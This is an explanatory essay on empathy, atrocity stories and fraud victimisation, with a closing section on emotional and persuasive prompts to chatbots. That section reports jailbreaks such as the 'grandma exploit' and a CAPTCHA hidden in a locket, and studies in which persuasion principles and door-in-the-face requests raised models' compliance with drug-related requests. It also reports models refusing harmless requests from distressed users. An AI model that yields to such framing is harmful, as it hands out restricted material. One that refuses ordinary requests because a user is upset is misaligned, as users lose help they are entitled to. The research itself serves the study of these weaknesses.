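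When the writer was distressed, participants who imagined the writer's feelings gave the rival more hot sauce than those who read objectively. The psychologist Tom Farsides reviewed the work in detail in *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?* (2015) and reported the average for each group. Converted into teaspoons, they are:

| | Imagined the writer's feelings | Read objectively |
|---|---|---|
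| Distressed writer | 1.85 | 1.29 |
| Untroubled writer | 1.46 | 1.82 |

The researchers also tested variants of the receptor genes for oxytocin and vasopressin, two hormones that affect social behaviour in animals. In both studies, they reported that the link between empathy and aggression depended on one variant of the oxytocin receptor gene (OXTR rs53576) and one of the vasopressin receptor gene (AVPR1a rs3). A second variant of the vasopressin receptor gene, rs1, made no difference. In the University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014), Poulin interpreted the results to mean that people who care about someone are motivated to help that person, and may harm a third party who is in the way. He compared this to soldiers who fight mainly to protect their comrades.

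Farsides argues that the first study does not support the claim. When the conflict had been harmful, people who felt more empathy reported somewhat more aggression, but the *p* value was .09, above the usual threshold of .05. The clear result (*p* < .001) was in conflicts that did little harm, where people with more empathy reported *less* aggression. The measure was also poor, because it counted calling the police or politely asking someone to stop as aggression, while punching someone every day for a month would have scored one point. Forty-three of the 69 students scored zero and only five scored more than one, so a handful of people could have produced the result.

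The table shows the main problem with the second study. Participants who felt for a distressed writer gave almost exactly as much hot sauce as those who read objectively about an untroubled one. The outlier was the group that read objectively about a distressed writer, which gave the least. Empathy may have raised aggression, or the instruction to be objective may have lowered it in that group for some unknown reason. Farsides could find no check that the instructions had changed anyone's empathy. Participants also knew that the study needed somebody to suffer pain, so some of the hot sauce they gave was cooperation, and giving more was a way to help a poor student win $20.

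The genetic results are the weakest part. Only 16 people in the first study had one of the oxytocin variants, which leaves about four for each combination of empathy and distress. Research on single "candidate" genes has a bad record even with much larger samples. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that hundreds of papers had linked to depression, using data from up to 443,000 people, and found that they predicted depression no better than genes picked at random. Meta-analyses of the same oxytocin variant have produced conflicting results on whether it has even a small effect on sociability. An interaction between a gene, an instruction and a story is even harder to detect reliably.

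Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study. If the hot sauce result is real, it resembles the favouritism towards Sheri Summers in that neither required any hostility towards the people who were left worse off.

### Better evidence on sympathy and hostility

A 2014 meta-analysis by David Vachon and colleagues found that empathy and aggression are barely related. The average correlation was −.11, so more empathic people tend to be very slightly less aggressive. That average could hide opposite effects in different situations, and politics is one place to look for them.

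In *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization* (2020), Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland reported a national survey of Americans in which people with more empathic concern showed a larger gap between their feelings about their own party and the other one. In an experiment, students read about a campus protest against a controversial speaker, during which a protester struck a bystander who wanted to hear the talk. The more empathic students were more willing to stop a speaker who was hostile to their own party, and more amused by the bystander's injury.

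The researchers measured people's general disposition but did not manipulate it, and wanting to silence a speaker is far from violence. Still, the results count against the idea that kind people are immune to partisan cruelty. Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe had found a likely explanation in 2017, when they surveyed Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. In all three samples, people who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. The reverse was true of people who felt more empathy for their own group. A general empathy score combines these two kinds of empathy.

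Experiments on punishment give a second part of the answer. Typically, a participant watches one player treat another unfairly and can spend money to respond. Marijke Leliveld and colleagues (2012) found that people high in empathic concern tended to compensate the victim, while people low in it tended to punish the offender. In *Compassion magnifies third-party punishment* (2019), Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues found that compassion for the victim made people punish more, largely because it made them more outraged. Both findings can be true if people who feel compassion prefer to help but will punish when that is their only option. The harm in these games is the loss of a small sum of money, though, which is far less serious than the death of a child.

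### Stories from both sides of current wars

In July 2014 Russian state television broadcast a woman's claim that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a three-year-old boy in Sloviansk. Journalists who went there found nobody who could confirm it. In May 2022 Ukraine's parliament dismissed its human rights ombudsman, Lyudmyla Denisova, partly because she had given graphic, unsubstantiated accounts of Russian soldiers raping children. She later said that she might have exaggerated and that she had wanted to persuade other countries to send weapons. United Nations investigators have since documented rapes by Russian soldiers.

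After Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, reports spread that the attackers had beheaded forty babies. Israel's records of the dead do not support this. In March 2024 a woman told Al Jazeera that Israeli soldiers were raping women at Gaza's al-Shifa hospital. The channel withdrew the report, and one of its former directors wrote that Hamas had investigated the claim and found it false. Both sides in this war have killed children, so a listener can't safely dismiss the next report of an atrocity either.

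Partisans usually notice this manipulation on the other side. Johanna Mamane's *The Weaponization of Empathy* (2025), published by the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that parts of the Western left redirected empathy from the victims of 7 October to the perpetrators. Mamane chose the forty essays, manifestos and media pieces she analysed because they exemplified the trend, so they cannot show how common it was, and she did not measure anyone's feelings. She also counts the charge that Israel committed genocide in Gaza among the rhetorical patterns that distort empathy, although whether the charge is true depends on what happened in Gaza. A critic of Israel could use the same method against Israel's supporters by choosing forty speeches that cited the murders of Israelis to justify bombing Gaza. Mamane's general point, that sympathy needs principles that apply to everyone, would hold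 in either case.

### When sympathy leads to aid

A person who feels sympathy for a victim wants the victim to be better off. Sympathy is most likely to do harm when an appeal shows only one side's suffering, names a culprit and offers no response except attack. It is more likely to lead to aid when people can help the victim directly and can also picture those an attack would hurt. Someone moved by an atrocity story can therefore ask what the proposed response would do for the victims and who else it would hurt.

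Those questions don't always rule out force. Iraq's occupation of Kuwait was killing people, and the war ended it. But the premature babies in Kuwait's hospitals died for lack of nurses, and a sympathetic listener who knew that would have asked how to get medical staff in or patients out. In Nayirah's version, soldiers had murdered the babies, so a listener who wanted to do something for them could only support the war.

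## Staged scam calls and the evidence on who is deceived

Anne and Jennifer DeStefano gave their accounts after they had learned the truth, and research on fraud victims mostly relies on the same kind of recollection. In Chicago, Yu, Mottola and colleagues staged a scam instead (*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, 2023). They invented a government agency, contacted 644 older people in its name and recorded what each person did.

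### The invented agency

All 644 people belonged to the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study of older people in the Chicago area. Their average age was almost 86, and they had an average of 16 years of education. Women made up 78% of the group, 92% were white, and 82 people had dementia.

The researchers called their agency the US Retirement Protection Task Force, which supposedly managed files that people needed for their Social Security pensions and Medicare health insurance. In October and November 2021, the team posted two letters to each person, emailed the 223 who had given an address, and had a live caller try everyone's phone twice. People were told that there had been unusual activity on their file and that the agency had to check the activity was genuine. The caller then asked for personal information, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number.

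Most people (441, or 68.5%) neither answered the phone nor called the agency. Another 97 (15.1%) spoke to the caller but had doubts and gave no information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) complied. About 12% of the whole sample gave personal information, and almost 5% gave the four digits.

The denominator of the 16.4% figure includes hundreds of people who never spoke to the caller. Of the 203 who did, 52% complied. Some of the others may have been screening their calls, but some may have been out, and nobody knows how they would have responded.

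Yu and colleagues think real fraudsters would succeed more often, because they name real agencies and pressure people, which this caller did not. But the researchers also defined compliance broadly, counting people who only confirmed that they had not changed their account, which is a natural answer to a real official. Roughly a quarter of the people who complied gave no personal information, and nobody lost any money.

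### What surveys and complaints leave out

Only 8.8% of the same people had told the researchers in interviews that they had been victims of fraud. Surveys count only frauds that people noticed, remember and are willing to admit. Complaint records miss even more, because the victim must also file a complaint. Older people may fear losing their independence if they admit a mistake with money. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 12 interview studies, and the reviewers rated all 12 as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

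Staged calls also expose every participant to the same approach. If lonely people report more fraud in a survey, they may be easier to persuade, or they may answer more calls from strangers. Yu and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because they recorded who picked up.

The experiment tested only one script, which relied on authority and on worry about benefits. The caller never asked anyone to help a person who was suffering. The results are therefore much better evidence about government impostors than about romance scams or pleas from a supposed grandchild.

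### Contact, engagement and loss

For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a non-profit organisation that collects consumer complaints. The BBB worked on the survey with Stanford University and the education foundation of FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Of the respondents, 47% had refused to engage with the scam, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money.

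Only 3% of people who reported a bogus tax demand had lost money, compared with 47% of those who reported a fraudulent online purchase. Among people the fraudster reached by phone, 11% lost money, compared with 53% of those who came across the scam on social media. Part of the difference comes from who reports, because someone who buys from a fake shop often discovers the fraud only after paying, while many people recognise a false tax demand at once and report it anyway.

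A personal trait can affect one of these steps without affecting the others. For example, heavy use of social media exposes people to more scams but does not necessarily make them easier to fool.

### Cognition and financial knowledge

In the Chicago experiment, 15 of the 19 people with dementia who spoke to the caller complied, compared with about half of the 184 without it, though 19 people are too few for a precise estimate. Comparing the people who complied with those who never spoke to the caller hides this difference, because 14% of each group had dementia. Speaking to the caller and complying therefore need to be analyzed as separate steps. Most of the people who complied, 91 of 106, did not have dementia.

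Despite its title, *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* reports no difference in average vulnerability scores between older people with cognitive decline and those without it. Among those with decline, people with better general cognition scored as more vulnerable, possibly because someone has to follow a fraudster's story before it can persuade them.

People who know more about money are generally better at resisting scams. Those who complied in Chicago averaged 73% on a test of financial literacy, and those who were sceptical averaged 80%. In the 2019 survey, people who lost money got an average of 2.7 of five financial questions right, compared with 3.3 for people who refused to engage. But DeLiema and colleagues note that in earlier research on investment fraud, victims knew more about finance than other people. Someone who follows the markets may be more willing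 to listen to an investment pitch and have more money to put into it.

The clearest difference in the Chicago experiment was in "scam awareness", and it remained when the researchers excluded people with dementia. People who complied scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower than the sceptics. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person who complied would have the lower score about 61% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance. The questionnaire also includes questions about whether people answer calls from unknown numbers and have trouble ending calls with telemarketers. Those habits very likely predict how people handle a staged phone call, so the result is weaker evidence about knowledge of fraud than the term "scam awareness" suggests.

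### Age and the size of the loss

The FBI's 2025 figures rise steeply with age. The averages below include complaints with no financial loss. HousingWire gives the exact total for the oldest group.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
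| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |

These losses do not show that older people are easier to deceive. AARP points out that older people tend to have more to lose. Large losses also drive up the totals. According to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*, losses of $100,000 or more made up 6% of the loss reports that people over 60 sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but 70% of the money.

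The FTC has repeatedly found that older people who report a fraud are less likely than younger people to have lost money to it. Older people may be better at avoiding losses, or more willing to report an attempt that failed. In the 2019 survey, people who lost money were two to three years younger on average than people who refused to engage. Age made no difference in Chicago, but nearly all the participants there were already old. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) conclude in *Age differences in trust and fraud* that researchers have not reached a consensus.

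Age seems to affect which scams people fall for. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, reports that adults under 60 are much more likely to report losing money to online shopping, investment and job scams. Older people are more likely to report losses to romance scams, government impostors and callers posing as friends or relatives, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*. Several of these scams exploit affection or fear.

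### Loneliness, bereavement and money trouble

In the 2019 survey, people who had lost money were somewhat lonelier than those who had not, averaging 4.5 against 4.0 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. They were also more likely to be widowed or divorced, and to have had nobody to discuss the offer with. In 2013, Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues found a larger gap in a national survey of older Americans. Among people who were both the most depressed and the least satisfied with their social lives, 14% reported being defrauded, compared with 4.1% of everyone else.

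In Chicago, loneliness scores were almost identical in all three groups. The conflicting findings may reflect the type of fraud, since companionship is most of what a romance scammer offers and a short call about a benefits file offers none. They may also reflect the direction of cause, since a survey taken after the fraud cannot show whether lonely people are easier to deceive or whether people become lonely after losing their savings and perhaps their family's respect.

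The evidence on money has the same problem. Of the victims in the 2019 survey, 38% said they probably or certainly could not find $2,000 in an emergency, compared with 20% of non-victims. Being short of money may have made a false prize or loan more tempting, or the fraud may have left the victims short. Sudden setbacks probably matter too. A 2011 FTC survey found that fraud was more common among people who had recently had a serious one, such as a death in the family, a divorce, an illness or the loss of a job.

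### Impulsiveness, overconfidence and earlier frauds

In a 2018 paper, Monica Whitty compared romance-scam victims with people who had never fallen for a mass-marketing fraud. The victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women who scored higher on impulsiveness and had a more addictive disposition. Whitty measured these traits after the fraud, but the fraud is less likely to have made victims impulsive than to have made them lonely.

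There is less evidence that overconfidence makes people easier to deceive. A 2014 study by Keith Gamble and colleagues of an earlier group from the same Chicago project found that people who overestimated their financial knowledge were more likely to report having been defrauded. Such people may see no reason to ask anyone else for advice.

Previous victimisation is a more consistent predictor, though perhaps not because of the victims' character. In *Who's at Risk and Why*, Hu, Andrade and Chen (2025) found that, among 8,151 Chinese adults aged 57 and over, earlier fraud was linked to encountering more fraud, falling for it and losing more money. Fraudsters sell one another lists of people who have paid before, so past victims are approached more often. In Chicago, where everyone got the same approach, 6.7% of the people who complied had reported an earlier fraud, compared with 12.6% of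 the sceptics. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that past victims are easier to persuade.

### Whether kind or trusting people are easier to deceive

There is no good evidence that empathic people are more likely to be victims of fraud, mainly because few researchers have measured empathy in victims. Whitty's 2018 comparison is one of the few studies that come close to measuring it, and the victims scored lower on kindness. In an earlier study of more than 800 users of a dating site, she and Tom Buchanan measured several traits, including agreeableness and loneliness. Only a tendency to idealise romantic partners stood out among victims.

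The results on trust are just as weak. Trust scores in Chicago averaged 24.6 among people who complied and 23.9 among sceptics. Chance could easily explain that difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,087 American adults and expected to find more victims among those who believed the world was fair or that people should obey authority, but neither belief made a difference. People who strongly believed the world was *unfair* reported more fraud (21% against 14%, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics), but they could well have come to believe this because they had been defrauded.

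Studies that focus on trust tend to be small. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* compares 51 older victims with 100 other people, and could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation. Cole (2024), in *Scammed by Love*, used data from 31 people to test the popular belief that romance-scam victims are lonely and too trusting.

Fraudsters exploit kindness. In *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, clinicians describe scammers who invented a shared trauma to take advantage of a client's generosity. Their account shows that the tactic exists and sometimes works, but it doesn't show that generous people are scammed more often than others.

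General surveys may also miss an effect of empathy, because most frauds don't rely on it. The frauds in the 2019 survey were largely fake technical support, tax demands, phishing and online shopping. Of the more than one million complaints the FBI received in 2025, only 662 were about charity fraud. Empathy might well predict who gives money to someone faking cancer without predicting who pays a fake tax inspector. To test this, researchers would have to measure people's empathy and then stage a plea for help, and nobody appears to have done that on the scale of the Chicago experiment.

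People's feelings during the fraud may matter more than their character. Among people in the 2019 survey who engaged with a fraudster, those who lost money were more likely to say they had felt rushed or intimidated, or had wanted to please the person they were dealing with. Victims may partly be explaining their loss to themselves in hindsight, but a fraudster can produce all of these feelings in someone with an ordinary temperament.

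### Why a risk profile misses most victims

Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, avoided some of the problems with hindsight by comparing older Americans' 2018 scores on a financial vulnerability questionnaire with their reports of fraud in 2022. Higher scores predicted more fraud (odds ratio 1.62, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.15), though the preprint has not been peer reviewed. In 2022, 10.2% of the people surveyed reported fraud, up from 5.0% in 2008.

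An odds ratio of 1.62 helps very little in finding individual victims. Suppose that 102 of a bank's 1,000 older customers will become fraud victims, and that the bank marks 250 customers as high-risk, whose odds of fraud are 1.62 times those of the other 750. The risk is then 13.8% in the marked group and 9.0% in the rest, or about 35 victims among the 250 and 67 among the 750. The bank would miss about two-thirds of the victims and mark about 215 customers who would not become victims. Even with an odds ratio of 3, slightly more than half of the victims would be outside the marked group.

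The split into 250 and 750 is invented, but whenever a modest risk factor is uncommon, most victims come from the larger group without it. Delaying unusual payments and calling a relative's saved number also protect people without the risk factor.

### Blame and silence

Many people nevertheless think of victims as a distinct and foolish type. In the 2019 survey, 43% of those who had refused to engage called fraud victims gullible, as did 36% of those who had lost money. Nearly a third of those who had lost money thought victims were probably at fault. An earlier FINRA Foundation study found that 47% of victims blamed themselves.

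*The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*, a 2025 paper, lists shame, guilt, depression and suicidal thoughts among the consequences of fraud. Victims who stay silent out of shame are worse off because nobody can warn them against paying again. Their silence also makes total losses very uncertain. Americans over 60 reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, but the FTC estimated that the true figure was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion.

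### Whether warnings and training work

In the 2019 survey, only 9% of people who had already heard of the scam they encountered lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not. DeLiema and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge protects people. It probably does, but by less than the gap suggests, because the scams people had heard of were often easier to spot. The tax scam was already notorious and fooled hardly anyone in the sample, while a new fake shop has no reputation.

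Knowing the script can help. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, people in Hong Kong describe callers who say "uncle, uncle" and wait for the victim to supply a nephew's name. One man advises others to hang up rather than guess.

In a 2014 study, Susanne Scheibe and colleagues warned previous fraud victims about a scam, then had a former telemarketer phone them with a mock scam two or four weeks later. Warnings about the same scam and warnings about a different one both reduced outright acceptance. People warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse flatly, but that warning was less effective after four weeks than after two, while the warning about a different scam did not weaken. Jeremy Burke and colleagues found in 2022 that a short video or text about investment fraud made people less likely to fall for a fraudulent offer, and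 that the benefit could last for months if people also got a reminder.

Workplace training against phishing emails has a mixed record. Employees of a German public body were still better at spotting them four months after a course, but not after six. Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large Californian health system over eight months. They reported in 2025 that the failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than among untrained ones. Opening a work email takes much less thought than sending away your savings, so the result may not carry over to larger frauds. None of these experiments tested warnings about scammers who pose as a relative in distress or who build a long romantic relationship with the victim.

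Someone else can also step in during the fraud. Of the people in the 2019 survey who had engaged with a scammer, 20% said that a bank, shop or other organisation had tried to stop them, and 51% of that group lost no money. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these attempts prevented losses. But when a cashier questions a customer buying $2,000 of gift cards, the intervention does not require the customer to remember a warning from six months earlier.

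## Emotional and persuasive prompts to chatbots

In April 2023, users of the chat service Discord found that its chatbot, Clyde, would give them forbidden instructions if they put the request in a story about bereavement. Gizmodo described a user who asked Clyde to play a dead grandmother who had known how to make an incendiary weapon and used to talk about it at bedtime. The user said they missed her, and Clyde answered affectionately in character. The OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), an automatically written entry in an AI incident database, reports that users also got instructions for making methamphetamine and malware.

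These prompts resemble the appeal made by the man on the railway platform, but they did more than mention a bereavement. They also gave the model a character to play and framed the request for instructions as a request for a bedtime story. Gizmodo described other versions that used a fictional script and mentioned no bereavement, so the role-play may have mattered more than the grief.

Deseret News, citing The Independent, reported that OpenAI, whose technology Clyde used, claimed to have fixed the loophole. That October, Denis Shiryaev, a user of X, showed Microsoft's Bing Chat a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and the chatbot refused to solve it. According to Slashdot's *Dead Grandma Locket Request Tricks Bing Chat's AI Into Solving Security Puzzle*, he then put the puzzle inside a picture of a locket, said the locket was his only memento of his dead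 grandmother, and asked for help reading the text inside. Bing Chat read it out.

Ubergizmo's *Bing Chat Tricked Into Solving CAPTCHAs By Exploiting An Unusual Request* (2023) attributes the trick's success to the changed context, which kept the model from recognising the puzzle as a CAPTCHA. If so, the locket might have worked without the sad story. Testing this would require trying the plain puzzle and the locket, each with and without the story. Shiryaev reported only two of those four combinations.

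### Seven principles of influence

Such comparisons are much easier to run on a chatbot than on people. The researchers who staged the scam in Chicago could hardly call the same people again with a slightly different script and expect the first call not to affect their response. A chatbot can start every conversation with no memory of the last, so researchers can send it the same request thousands of times, changing one detail.

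Much of the early research looked for any wording that would get a model to give forbidden answers. Zeng and colleagues, for example, reported in 2024 that persuasive rewriting succeeded in over 92% of cases within ten attempts on models of that time. To measure the effect of the persuasion itself, researchers also need to test a matched request without it as a control.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) used such controls in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. The persuasive versions used seven principles of influence from the work of Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. Compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

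In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models that reason in text before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked only about regulated drugs and related chemicals, choosing six that the models neither always refused nor always explained. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. Overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

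| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Control | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model had already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour that had cost the user more effort | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 54% | 63% |
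| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% |

All 21 model-principle pairings showed an increase, and 19 of these were statistically significant. Commitment accounted for much of the total, and the other six principles produced an average rise of about 12 percentage points. The models were still susceptible when they reasoned, although their reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

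Although the control prompts all covered the same six substances, compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than any principle produced. Incidental features of a prompt, such as its format or the scene it sets, can evidently change a model's answer at least as much as deliberate persuasion. The table is therefore a poor guide to which principle is strongest, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge.

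The percentages also apply only to borderline requests, because the team left out substances that the models always refused. A model that complies 16 percentage points more often with requests about a sedative might still refuse every request about a nerve agent. An answer counted as full compliance if it gave specific quantities, temperatures or yields, whether or not anyone could follow it successfully.

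### Asking for less after a refusal

When a chatbot refuses a request, users often come back with a smaller one. Among people, this is a known sales technique called "door in the face". In the original experiment, by Cialdini and colleagues in 1975, 50.0% of people agreed to a request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller request. Later reviews found a much smaller average effect. Psychologists still disagree about whether people comply because they feel guilty for refusing, because they feel they should match the other person's concession, or because the second request seems small compared with the first.

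Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the door-in-the-face technique on nine models in August 2026. The small request was for an opinion on which institution of a certain type most deserved some criticism. The large one was for a ranking of every such institution, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed. Jordan ran 60 such pairs ten times each. Two other AI models judged the answers, and an answer counted as compliance only if both agreed.

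| Model | Asked directly | After the larger request | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
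| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about equally often when asked directly, but the technique made one answer more often and the other less often. It also failed on all three models that Meincke and colleagues had persuaded with their seven principles, making Haiku 4.5 less compliant and leaving the other two about as compliant as before. Meincke and colleagues describe susceptibility to persuasion as a general property of language models. Jordan's results suggest that it depends on the technique and the model, and that a model's response to praise does not predict its response to a plea.

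Jordan also tested the small request after the model had just refused a large request on an unrelated topic. All nine models were more willing to grant the small request after refusing its larger version than after refusing the unrelated one, so backing down helped with every model. Refusing an unrelated request made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing to answer the next question, but made five other models less willing.

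The technique did not significantly increase compliance on any of the six models when Jordan tested it on requests from publicly available safety tests that the models sometimes refused, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. Most of these requests were for usable things such as instructions or code. Rewriting the requests made far more difference. When Jordan turned 265 requests for usable material into requests for an explanation of the same topic, 263 got an answer every time, though none of the 265 came from the most harmful set.

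Jordan's proposed explanation is that a model tends to stay consistent with its last reply. A model that has declined to call a ranking objectively true can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has declined to write a piece of code cannot so easily write a smaller piece of the same code. If that is right, persistence alone may often make a model firmer in its refusal. But the main experiment used a single kind of question, and every model except GPT-5 mini was a version its company can change without notice.

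### Distress that makes a model refuse

An upset user might also get less help than a calm one. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests from public test sets. They left each request unchanged but put an opening before it in which the user claimed to feel either calm or upset (anxious or overwhelmed). They tested two small models whose internal workings anyone can inspect, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

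Miao and colleagues counted refusals and also measured whether distress moved the model's internal state towards refusing. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. They recorded the activations just before the model began its reply, then proceeded as follows.

1. Using only requests with a calm opening, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell from the activations whether the model would refuse or answer. They kept the layer where this worked best.
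2. The classifier gives each number in the list a weight. Together, after rescaling, the weights define a direction, *w*, that points from answering towards refusing.
3. To find how far a request lies along that direction, they multiplied each activation by the matching weight and added up the results. This sum is the projection.
4. They subtracted the projection of the calm version from that of the distressed version and divided by σ, the standard deviation of the projections for calm requests.

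If *h* stands for the list of activations, the shift is

Δ*q* = *w* · (*h*<sub>distressed</sub> − *h*<sub>calm</sub>) / σ.

Suppose the list had only two numbers and *w* was (0.6, 0.8). A calm request with activations (1, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.2. If the distressed version has activations (2, 2.5), its projection is 3.2. With σ at 0.5, distress has moved the projection two standard deviations towards refusal.

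Both models refused harmless requests more often when the user was distressed. Qwen refused 22.9% of harmless requests from distressed users, compared with 6.3% from calm ones. Llama refused 21.4% and 17.2%, a difference of only a handful of requests. In one case, Qwen wrote a short story about a heroin user for a calm person, but when the user mentioned anxiety, it refused and suggested a health professional. Other replies to distressed users were kind but didn't answer the question.

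Compliance with harmful requests did not shift consistently. Llama complied with none of them in either condition, and Qwen's compliance went from 1.6% to 0.5%. These models nearly always refuse the kind of requests in the test sets, so the experiment provides little evidence about borderline cases like the drug requests in the persuasion studies. But compliance had plenty of room to rise and did not, which suggests that a user's distress is not enough to break down refusals in general.

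The internal measure provides limited evidence. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction increased refusals, so the direction has some effect on the model's behavior. But when the researchers reversed the part of the emotional shift that they could trace to refusal, Llama's refusals of harmless requests fell by 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for a push of the same size in a random direction. The large improvement they report, to 7.3% on both models, came from multiplying the correction by 20 for Llama and by 10 for Qwen. Miao and colleagues say that the amplified correction does not show how much of the refusal the emotional shift had caused. The amplified correction also turned 18 of Qwen's 61 sympathetic answers into plain ones.

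The comparison also lacks a request with no opening. People rarely say they feel calm before asking a question, and doing so may have made the models more willing to help. The calm opening could therefore account for part of the gap.

### What is known about pity

The users in these experiments expressed anxiety but did not plead or, like the man on the platform, say that a refusal would make the suffering worse. The seven principles do not include pity, and retreating to a smaller request does not involve suffering. There is controlled evidence that authority and flattery can raise a model's compliance, by 10 and 7 points respectively in the 2026 persuasion study, and mixed evidence about persistence. There is less evidence about pity, and it is less direct.

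The most suggestive evidence comes from the unity test in the 2025 study, in which the user said that few people understood them and asked the model to insult them. When the user also claimed to feel as close to the model as family, it complied 47% of the time. Without that claim, it complied 2% of the time, compared with 19% for a bare request to be insulted elsewhere in the study. Expressing loneliness alone therefore rarely worked, and may have made the model less willing to comply. A sympathetic person would also refuse, since insulting someone who sounds lonely seems cruel, so the test can't show how the model would respond if complying seemed kind.

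In *Say It Differently*, a paper mainly about jailbreaks, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones. They found that pleading did little and sadness had a middling effect, while curiosity worked about as well as fear. If that pattern holds, an emotional tone helps a harmful request succeed when it makes the user seem harmless, and begging may not do that. Miao and colleagues cite *FreakOut-LLM* (2026) as evidence that exposing a model to stressful material first can make it more willing to answer harmful requests.

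A direct test would present one borderline request with several introductions of equal length. One would describe suffering that an answer could relieve, another would describe the same situation without the suffering, and a third would come from an expert. Experiments in which simulated patients press a model for drugs come closer to this test, because the patient's pain is the reason for the request.

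Testing for the identifiable victim effect would require comparing appeals about one named sufferer with appeals about a large group, which neither the persuasion studies nor the work on distress did. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because models are trained on text that includes many descriptions of the Rokia experiment and far fewer of its failed replications. A model asked how much it would give to a starving girl might therefore reproduce the published finding from its training text. A better test would measure something textbooks do not describe, such as whether the model breaks one of its own rules more readily for one patient than for fifty.

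### Why emotional wording might change a refusal

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models imitate people, complying where someone in their training text would defer to an expert or do a favour for a relative. Models could respond to grief for the same reason, but this explanation fits almost any result. People in books and on internet forums sometimes give in to sad stories, sometimes see through them, and sometimes comfort someone instead of doing what they ask. Imitation could therefore explain both compliance with the grandmother prompts and Qwen's suggestion of a health professional.

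Another possibility is that the story changes the model's estimate of what the user wants. A grieving grandchild seems less likely than an anonymous stranger to be planning an attack. This would explain why emotion can either raise or lower compliance, since an anxious person who asks for a story about heroin may seem more likely to be in danger from it. Taking what a user says into account is often sensible, at least until others have copied the story. But this can't explain why praising the model also raised compliance, since praise is no evidence of why someone wants to make a drug.

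A third explanation is that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for refusal. A plea may strengthen a model's tendency to help until it outweighs the tendency to refuse, and warmth training might strengthen the tendency to help further. But distress made the two small models less helpful with harmless requests. The explanation fits this result only if raters rewarded comforting replies to upset users so strongly that the models learned to offer comfort instead of an answer.

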